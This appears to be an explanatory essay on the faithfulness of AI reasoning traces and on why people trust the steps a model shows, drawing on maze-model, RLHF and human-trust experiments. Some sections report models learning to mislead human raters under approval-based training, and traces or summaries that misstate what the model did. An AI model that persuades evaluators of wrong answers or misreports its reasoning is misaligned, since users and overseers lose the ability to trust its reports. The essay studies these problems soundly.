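On new mazes of the same type, the model without logs found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model with the right logs and 83.3% for the model with swapped logs. None of the traces behind the swapped-log model's correct paths was valid. On a cave-like type of maze, the model with swapped logs scored 89.1%, and the model with the right logs scored 56.2%.

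Further training that rewarded correct paths did not reliably fix the traces either. On the cave-like mazes, the accuracy of the model with the right logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other type of maze, both figures rose. A reward for the final answer does not directly reward valid steps, so the steps can get worse while the answers improve.

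Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar gap with questions in ordinary English. They trained small models to identify the type of question, quote the relevant fact and then answer. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. One question was where else a man worked while he was employed at a university. A model trained on incorrect traces quoted a fact about his work at an air force college several years earlier, then correctly answered that he worked at a history museum.

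The researchers also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. Training on the long traces of DeepSeek R1 gave the most accurate models, but people rated those traces the hardest to interpret, at 3.39 out of 5, and gave them 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. People found the short, orderly traces much clearer, though models trained on them were less accurate. A company that optimises traces for either model accuracy or clarity to readers should therefore not expect to get the other automatically.

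*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" has led researchers to assume a link between good steps and good answers when they should have tested for one.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier systems. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and knew nothing but mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after further training of a general model with 8 billion parameters, but that model is still small, and they caution that nobody knows exactly what it had learned before. The swapped-log models had also learned to work with irrelevant traces, which developers do not normally train models to do. When Lanham and colleagues replaced an ordinary model's trace with rows of dots, its accuracy was no better than with no trace, so the content of its normal traces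 seems to have mattered. The maze result shows that a gain in accuracy does not prove that the steps mean what they seem to mean, but it does not show that a frontier model's steps are meaningless. Subbarao Kambhampati co-authored both studies and the one by Palod and colleagues, so more replications by other groups would be useful.

### What training on approval rewards

Models don't need any intention to deceive in order to produce convincing errors. Ordinary training can reward them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on the predictions. If the raters approve an output when they think it is right, the expected approval is

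pH + (1 − p)F

where p is again the model's accuracy, and H and F are the raters' right-acceptance and wrong-acceptance rates. Training can raise this number by making the model more accurate. It can also raise it by making wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time (p), and that its answers win approval 80% of the time when they are right (H) and 50% of the time when they are wrong (F). Overall approval is then 68%. If the model learns to write more persuasively when it is wrong and F rises to 70%, approval rises to 76%. To get the same gain through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 87% of the time. On a hard task, persuasiveness may well be easier to improve than accuracy.

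*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this happens in practice. It compares training on an imperfect reward with training on an oracle that rewards only correct answers, or programs that pass every test. Under the imperfect reward, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. Under the oracle, correctness went up but human approval rose only slightly or fell. This points to the imperfect reward as the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. But the oracle did not produce good explanations either, since it rewarded correct results and, as with the maze traces, not the explanations themselves. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

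*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines newer models and argues that alignment training gives them a tendency to depart from what a task asks them to report, without saying so. It sorts 5,640 reasoning traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 by how they lead to the output. One category is for traces that reason towards a faithful summary but are followed by an unfaithful one. The classification concerns whether models do the task as given, so it does not show whether approval training has made their errors more persuasive to people.

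Valmeekam and colleagues point out that developers usually apply little or no direct reward to the text of a trace. The pressure to please raters therefore falls mainly on the reply. I'd guess that polished explanations in the reply deserve more suspicion in this respect than a rambling trace, but I don't know of an experiment that compares the two directly.

### How an incomplete trace can still be evidence

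Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that reasoning text improves results but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Even when it doesn't, a reader might still learn something from it.

Suppose a model rules out two of four options by calculation, then chooses between the other two based on the professor's opinion. Its trace shows the calculation but leaves out the professor's opinion. This trace counts as unfaithful in the hint experiment, but the calculation did eliminate two options, and a reader can check it.

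*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection to the hint experiments and proposes another test. It replaces each trace that didn't mention the hint with three dots and asks for the answer again. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to the original answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the distinction more formally. A trace is *necessary* if the answer depends on it. It is *complete* if, once you know the trace, the question adds almost no information about the answer. A trace can be necessary without being complete, as in the example with the professor.

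The case for traces is strongest on tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps, because the information it needs to reach the answer then has to pass through the text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step in a correct trace and making the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems.

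Those three sets did not all use the same kinds of alteration, so Jia and Mu also compared results for the same kind. Changing a number had an effect in 64.5% of runs on hard multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on the school problems. A second model showed the same pattern, but it was weaker in a third that had been trained with reinforcement learning to correct itself. All three models are small. The result supports the defenders of traces, but it also means that a wrong step is most likely to produce a wrong answer where the model depends most on its steps.

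*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the post's title, chain of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". Young describes a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, that developers can usefully monitor traces that do not exactly mirror a model's computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats imperfect faithfulness as a research problem to solve, and asks anyone who uses traces as evidence to test whether the traces are representative.

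I find this persuasive for tasks whose intermediate results a model can write down and use, but not for every difficult task. Counting identical items is hard for models, but a note made halfway through does not help much, because nothing marks which item the model had reached. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the typical model used 224 times as many tokens, but the median gain in how far the models could count was zero.

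## Why readers trust the steps they are shown

A reasoning trace can only help readers who examine it, and many people accept an AI's answer with little examination, even when it comes without reasons. Showing steps therefore adds to existing deference. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why steps might add trust. Experiments with AI directly support some of these, while others are still extrapolations from older research on how people judge arguments.

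### Following an answer without reasons

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some people worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which followed hidden instructions to get some questions right and others wrong. In the first experiment, people who could consult the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

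Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But accepting advice from a usually reliable source can be reasonable. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tried to rule out that explanation by using questions that their chosen model almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question.

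In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later one, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Accuracy improved a little when each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, but people with AI still got only 17% right, compared with 33% for people without it. The advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, they declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

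The advice was bad, but participants may not have expected it to be. Someone used to a good chatbot could reasonably assume that it would be reliable about films. These experiments therefore show that deference can be harmful, but they don't show that participants were careless to defer.

A chatbot's reply can contain reasons as well as an answer, which makes it hard to tell how much people defer to the answer alone. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the two in an experiment with 420 undergraduates. The students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then got advice from an AI on five of them. Some saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer, while others chatted with the AI for up to five minutes as it argued for its answer.

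The last of the five was always a question that the student had answered correctly and very confidently (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. After the bare line, 17% of students switched to it. After a conversation, 42% did. For comparison, the paper's formula for switching by chance, (1 − confidence)/2, gives about 2.5% at that level of confidence. The results also depended on how the AI had done on the first four questions, and on whether students had learned the right answers:

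| The AI's earlier advice | Students learned the right answers? | Switched after bare answer | Switched after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | yes | 25% | 67% |
| Always wrong | yes | 6% | 21% |
| Always right | no | 19% | 38% |
| Always wrong | no | 16% | 48% |

Students who got no feedback were about as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Much everyday use of AI is similar, because people tend to ask about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right.

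The gap between 17% and 42% suggests that reasons can increase deference a lot, but a static list of steps might add less than a conversation. The researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things, and it could respond to each student's objections.

Reasons can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they know something about the subject. In two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about a question that the student had answered confidently. When the AI disagreed, students switched to its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.82. The last conversation was about a question on which the student was unsure. In the first experiment, students switched in that conversation 76% of the time when the AI was right and 82% when it was wrong, so its arguments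 gave them no measurable help in telling the two apart when they most needed advice.

### Any reason at all

People may be responding to the presence of a reason more than to its content. In a classic 1978 study, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, an experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first with five pages. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, 94% agreed. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone at a copier has to make copies.

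The empty reason no longer helped when the experimenter had twenty pages to copy. In that case 24% of people agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty one and 42% with the real one. People seem to have accepted an empty reason only when they were asked for a small favor. By analogy, a display with no real content might sway someone who wants a film's release date but not a doctor who is choosing a dose. That is a guess, since a doctor in a hurry may not treat each dose as a decision that needs more care.

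Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They built a prototype that recommended food and had three groups, 30 people in all, use it. One group saw no explanation, one saw a real explanation, and one saw an empty explanation like those in the copier study. The empty explanations produced similar trust to the real ones, but with so few people in each group, the study could have missed a considerable difference. It also measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong recommendations.

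There is some evidence that empty explanations raise trust in a machine, but it is still conjecture that they make people accept more wrong answers from a language model. Testing this would require comparing people who see only the answer, people who also see an empty explanation, and people who see real steps. The experiment by Jones and colleagues has no group with empty explanations, so it cannot show how much of the 25-point gap came from the arguments themselves.

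### Agreement with the verdict

A reader who already believes an answer may not look hard at the steps. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard demonstrated this with short logical arguments in their 1983 paper *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. In one example, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. People accepted 71% of such arguments, but only 10% of those whose conclusions were both invalid and unbelievable. When the conclusion did follow, they accepted 89% of the believable ones and 56% of the unbelievable ones.

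These figures give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that this difference comes from the choice of model, not from people reasoning worse about believable conclusions. They argued that belief mainly makes people readier to accept an argument, which would be a change in acceptance bias rather than discrimination.

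Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, looked for something similar in AI explanations. They had 800 American crowd workers each judge one explanation, which came with an image and a short description of a social situation and ended in a verdict that the behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The 400 situations came from a collection that labels each one by its annotators' consensus. The researchers prepared each situation with both verdicts, so half the verdicts contradicted the label.

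Some of the explanations had no flaws. In each of the others, the researchers planted one by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or making up a detail that was in neither the image nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system to make similar judgments.

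| Explanation | Said it had an error | ...when verdict matched label | ...when verdict went against label | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most of the contradictions and made-up details but missed about 60% of the omissions. They can spot a contradiction by comparing two lines, but nothing on the screen marks a missing step. Park and colleagues add that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to state. In the opening kidney-dose example, the display omits the fact that the chart gives the weight in pounds. A summary leaves a similar gap when it omits a doubt that appears in the trace.

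Omissions also appear to be common. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify explanations from six models, omissions were the main type of error, accounting for roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. The models were also poor at finding omissions in the planted explanations, so asking a second AI to check the steps would not necessarily solve the problem.

People who missed a planted flaw gave almost the same ratings as people who saw an explanation without one. Those who missed the flaw averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 among those who reported an error. Across the whole study, agreement and trust rose together (correlation 0.82), and people who gave higher ratings reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues caution that this does not show that agreement makes people pay less attention. Noticing an error could instead give people a reason to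 disagree.

The figures for the two verdicts are better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose which verdict each participant saw. When the verdict went against the label, reports of errors rose by 17 to 27 points for flawed explanations, but also by 23 points for clean ones. The d′ for telling flawed explanations from clean ones was lower with this verdict than with the matching one, at 1.53 compared with 1.88 for contradictions and 0.56 compared with 1.25 for omissions. The 4% for clean explanations probably represents only a handful of people, so the higher d′ values are rough. A verdict that people found wrong seems to have made them more suspicious of any explanation, without making them better at finding the flawed ones.

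Some of the 27% who reported an error in clean explanations that ended in the wrong verdict may have been right. The study counts their reports as false alarms because the explanations had none of the three planted flaws. But if moral verdicts can be right or wrong at all, these explanations must contain an error somewhere, because valid steps cannot lead to a wrong answer.

The steps influenced people, but less than the verdict did. When the reasoning had no planted flaw, average agreement was 5.86 if the verdict matched the label and 2.54 if it did not, a difference of more than 3 points. When the verdict matched, planting the most damaging flaw lowered agreement by about 1.2 points.

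It is unclear how far these results extend beyond moral judgment. Most adults have an opinion on whether a behaviour is acceptable before they read any explanation, and calculation cannot settle the question. Someone asking a model for an unfamiliar drug dose may have no prior opinion for the answer to match. The study also asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary readers are not asked this and may well notice fewer errors.

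### Confident wording

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested this in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004) by describing two financial analysts who forecast whether stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the analyst who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that analyst was overconfident.

Park and colleagues varied the wording of their explanations independently of the flaws, making it hedged (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), neutral, or confident (with phrases such as "it is evident that"). Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but average agreement and trust hardly changed.

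Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize explanations less. The percentages support a slightly weaker conclusion, because they appear to include the clean explanations. The three kinds of flawed explanation alone would average about 58%, well above any of these figures. Some of the drop could therefore come from readers raising fewer false alarms about clean explanations. The effect was strongest for omissions, so readers probably did miss more real flaws, but the averages do not show how much their ability to tell flawed explanations from clean ones changed.

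In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of the steps affected whether people accepted an answer. They showed each of 68 people six answers to yes-or-no factual questions, along with reasoning steps. Some displays ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with an expression of doubt, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of the answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the doubtful one. Trust and confidence in the decision were also highest with the confident sentence and lowest with the doubtful one.

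The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why only one found an effect on trust. Sun and colleagues used an explicit statement about certainty, which is harder to overlook than a few adverbs. Their participants also saw all three versions and could compare them, whereas each of Park's participants saw one explanation. The AI's confidence can also matter more on a factual question than on a moral one on which people already have a view.

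Sun and colleagues planted an error in half of their displays. People accepted 86% of the answers that came with flawed steps, compared with 94% when the steps were right. This difference does not establish overreliance, because the answers themselves may all have been correct. The paper's printed example asks whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed display places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Both versions give the correct answer, "no".

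If the other questions worked the same way, all of these acceptance rates are for right answers (H), and the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept wrong ones (F). Someone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer and ignore the faulty step. On this reading, the planted errors and the expressions of doubt both led people to reject right answers. The confident sentence improved decisions by 5 points, but only because there were no wrong answers to accept.

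The evidence that wording changes how people respond is fairly good. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the wording matches the answer's chance of being right. Neither study linked the two, so readers could not use the tone to judge whether an answer was right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did link them by adjusting explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

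### Length, effort and waiting

Length can substitute for quality when readers have little reason to think hard. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found this in 1984 by giving students either three or nine arguments for a compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take it paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

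Steyvers and colleagues tested this most directly for AI explanations by asking people how likely language models' answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. If people act on that confidence, longer explanations increase acceptance bias, as the persuasive display did in the earlier invented example.

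Readers might also see a long trace as a sign of hard work. Justin Kruger and colleagues showed in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) that people rated a poem more highly when they believed it had taken the poet 18 hours instead of 4. In 2011 Ryan Buell and Michael Norton reported that people could prefer a slower travel website to an instant one if the slower site displayed the work it was doing. A chatbot that streams its steps or shows a running timer may have a similar effect. This is conjecture, because the experiment on explanation length does not separate the effect of perceived effort from the effect of the additional text.

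A long wait for an answer could suggest careful work to one reader and hesitation to another. Among people, a quick reply usually sounds more certain than a slow one. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* (2023) is about how people attribute confidence to machines, and response speed is one cue they might use.

Sun and colleagues tested timing with three groups of participants. One group saw the steps together with the answer, one saw them after a short delay that depended on their length, and one had to click a button to reveal them. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, and they reported no significant effect of format on acceptance, trust or confidence.

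This result is imprecise because each group had only 22 or 23 people. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the delayed and instant groups, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −3 to +15 points. An effect as large as that of the certainty sentences is well within that range. The sentences were easier to test because every participant saw all three versions, so differences between people mattered less. Acceptance was also high throughout, which left little room for improvement. The experiment gives companies no reason to think that a timer or a closed panel makes users more careful, but it does not show that timing is irrelevant.

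### Ease of reading and the formats people prefer

Text that is easy to read can seem more true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easy-to-read ones true. The content was the same, so only the ease of reading could have made the difference.

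A smooth explanation can also make readers overestimate their own understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil report that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, after trying to write out how the devices work. Someone who agrees with a model's steps while reading them may similarly be unable to reproduce them a minute later.

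These ideas fit reasoning displays well, but the evidence is indirect. A proper test would hold the steps constant and change only how easy they are to read. The studies of AI displays usually change the content or structure at the same time, including Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They compared six ways of presenting a solution from GPT-5, with 50 participants recruited in university classes:

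- a direct answer without worked steps
- ordinary step-by-step reasoning
- the reasoning behind the most common answer from several attempts, with a score for how often the attempts agreed
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems, solved in order
- a general template filled in for the problem.

The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it. Participants also rated how easy each format was to understand, from 1 to 5, and chose an overall favourite. (Five people's votes were for none of the six.)

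| Format | Chose it as favourite | Reported an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

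People preferred the format that gives a plan and then a solution, but they found only 57.1% of the planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in the ordinary step-by-step format. They also rated the step-by-step format easiest to understand, which does not fit well with the view that easy reading mainly misleads. Clear steps can make readers overconfident, but they can also make errors easier to check for. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the reader knows enough to check.

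Lim and colleagues emphasise that people's preferences did not match their performance. The preference was slight, at 13 votes (26%) to 11 (22%) among 50 people. The differences in false alarms are also uncertain. Each participant checked one problem in each of six formats, and only some of the solutions contained errors, so each false-alarm rate is based on perhaps 25 judgments. The lowest and highest rates, 7.7% and 20.8%, would fit 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

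The difference in finding errors is much larger and harder to dismiss, but the formats were not all tested on the same kinds of problem. On factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problems and template formats, so the template's low score may partly reflect harder material. Comparing the plan with the ordinary steps is fairer, because both had errors planted in arithmetic and logic problems.

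People were partly right about what helped them. The largest group, 13 of the 50, chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and in the test people found 90.5% of the planted errors in it. They also reported more nonexistent errors in it than in any other format. A lawyer checking a contract might accept those false alarms, because each takes a few minutes to dismiss and a missed error could do far more harm. A company that chose its display by overall popularity would have picked the plan, in which people missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

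## What earlier kinds of explanation did to decisions

Before language models wrote out reasoning traces, researchers spent years testing whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. Most of the systems they tested produced only a label or a number, such as "positive review" or "$1,200,000", so researchers had to get the explanation from another source.

### Weights, highlights, examples and heat maps

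*Feature weights* show how much each part of the input counted towards the output. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum, such as a base price plus a fixed amount for each square foot and each bathroom. The interface can show these weights directly, so the display is faithful. A more complex model has no such weights, so researchers approximate them. A popular method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. This sum describes the model only roughly, and only for inputs close to the original.

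*Highlighted words* apply the same idea to text. LIME leaves different words out of a review to find which ones most affect the verdict, and the interface colours those words. An image *heat map* colours the regions that most affected the output. *Similar examples* are training cases that resemble the new case or that influenced the model's answer to it.

Designers hoped that users would compare these reasons with what they already knew. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and its heat map marks a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But this check works only if wrong answers tend to come with strange-looking reasons.

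### Why early results looked good

Several early studies reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, went back over eight such results and concluded that the AI would have done better still without the person. Three of them show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI and explanations | AI alone |
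|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 74% | 75% |

These explanations, like the persuasive display in the earlier example, could have raised accuracy just by making people accept more answers. If acceptance of both right and wrong answers from the AI in the first row rose by 10 points, accuracy would rise by 7.4 points, whatever the explanations contained.

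### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants in the main study could earn a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

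Some people worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves, in the same tone and at the same length. These arguments are the closest of the older explanations to a modern reasoning display, since a wrong answer came with a fluent case for it.

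On the beer reviews, people who saw the answer and the AI's confidence averaged 89% accuracy, which beat both the AI and people working alone (82% in this study). Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert picked the highlights.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer changed people's decisions in a way the averages don't show. It helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The AI got 42 beer reviews right and 8 wrong, so the two effects could cancel out only if F rose about five times as much as H. The gap between F and H therefore probably narrowed a little.

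On the book reviews, people who saw the highlights did 5% better on the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious, and that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, came to rely on the AI less. The AI got only eight reviews wrong in each set, so the result also depends a lot on which eight they were.

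The AI's confidence scores already indicated which answers were more likely to be wrong. In each set of reviews, the AI got 7 of its 25 least confident answers wrong, but only 1 of the other 25. Participants could therefore see where to be careful without reading any highlights. Every group that saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence, so the study doesn't show how explanations compare with an answer alone.

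### A transparent model with a visible mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see exactly how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, which included $350,000 for each bathroom.

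The test ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who saw the weights could work out that the bathrooms alone had added $1,050,000, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw no weights did. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The evidence was weaker for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately than the others, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

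People who saw a model with only two weights were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, and the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had overwhelmed people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. This differs from persuasion, because a person can miss a mistake without finding the explanation especially convincing.

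### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It converted their results into a common unit, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

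When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People who scored 81% alone on the birds reached 90% with its help. People who scored 55% alone on the reviews reached only 69%, which was below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

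Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. They conclude that researchers may want to give this line of work less emphasis. I think that goes too far, because an average near zero could combine explanations that help with explanations that harm. The team had too few studies to test whether the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI.

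It was also unclear whether the overall loss would persist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. But the same three researchers found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review limited to generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and the October 2026 edition covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone.

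This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The result is exploratory, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Even if the association is real, explanations could produce it just by persuading people to follow the AI, which was usually better than people at the decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

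### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations have helped in some experiments, and Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* offers a reason. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the reader check the answer. The benefit therefore depends on how the time, effort and knowledge needed to check an answer compare with those needed to solve the problem alone.

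Highlighting source text makes only some answers easy to check. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article. The reader can check the answer in seconds. Now suppose it labels a film review "positive" and highlights praise for the special effects. The review might still end by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to check the label.

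Faithfulness matters little for this purpose. If the AI got Einstein's birthplace from memory and found the sentence afterwards, the sentence still supports the answer. An inaccurate AI can still help. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI is right 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. A user who is 80% accurate alone would accept its correct answers and solve the rest, scoring 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

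Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where they judged that it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so without explanations too. The successes include a quiz game and questions answered from Wikipedia.

Fok and Weld's classification of the explanations fits the results almost suspiciously well. They made it after the results were public, and some of its distinctions are narrow. For example, they count written arguments about long documents as checkable in one interactive study but not in a study with fixed text. They also count the quiz game as a success, while Bansal and colleagues, who include Weld, list it among the studies in which the AI did better alone.

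### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea by directly varying the effort involved. Across five studies, they asked 731 people to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path, which went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

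The highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50-by-50 grids) but not in easy ones (10-by-10 grids), where people could quickly find the exit themselves. A path written out as "left, up, right" and so on did no better than the answer alone, because it was slow to follow. Raising the reward for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

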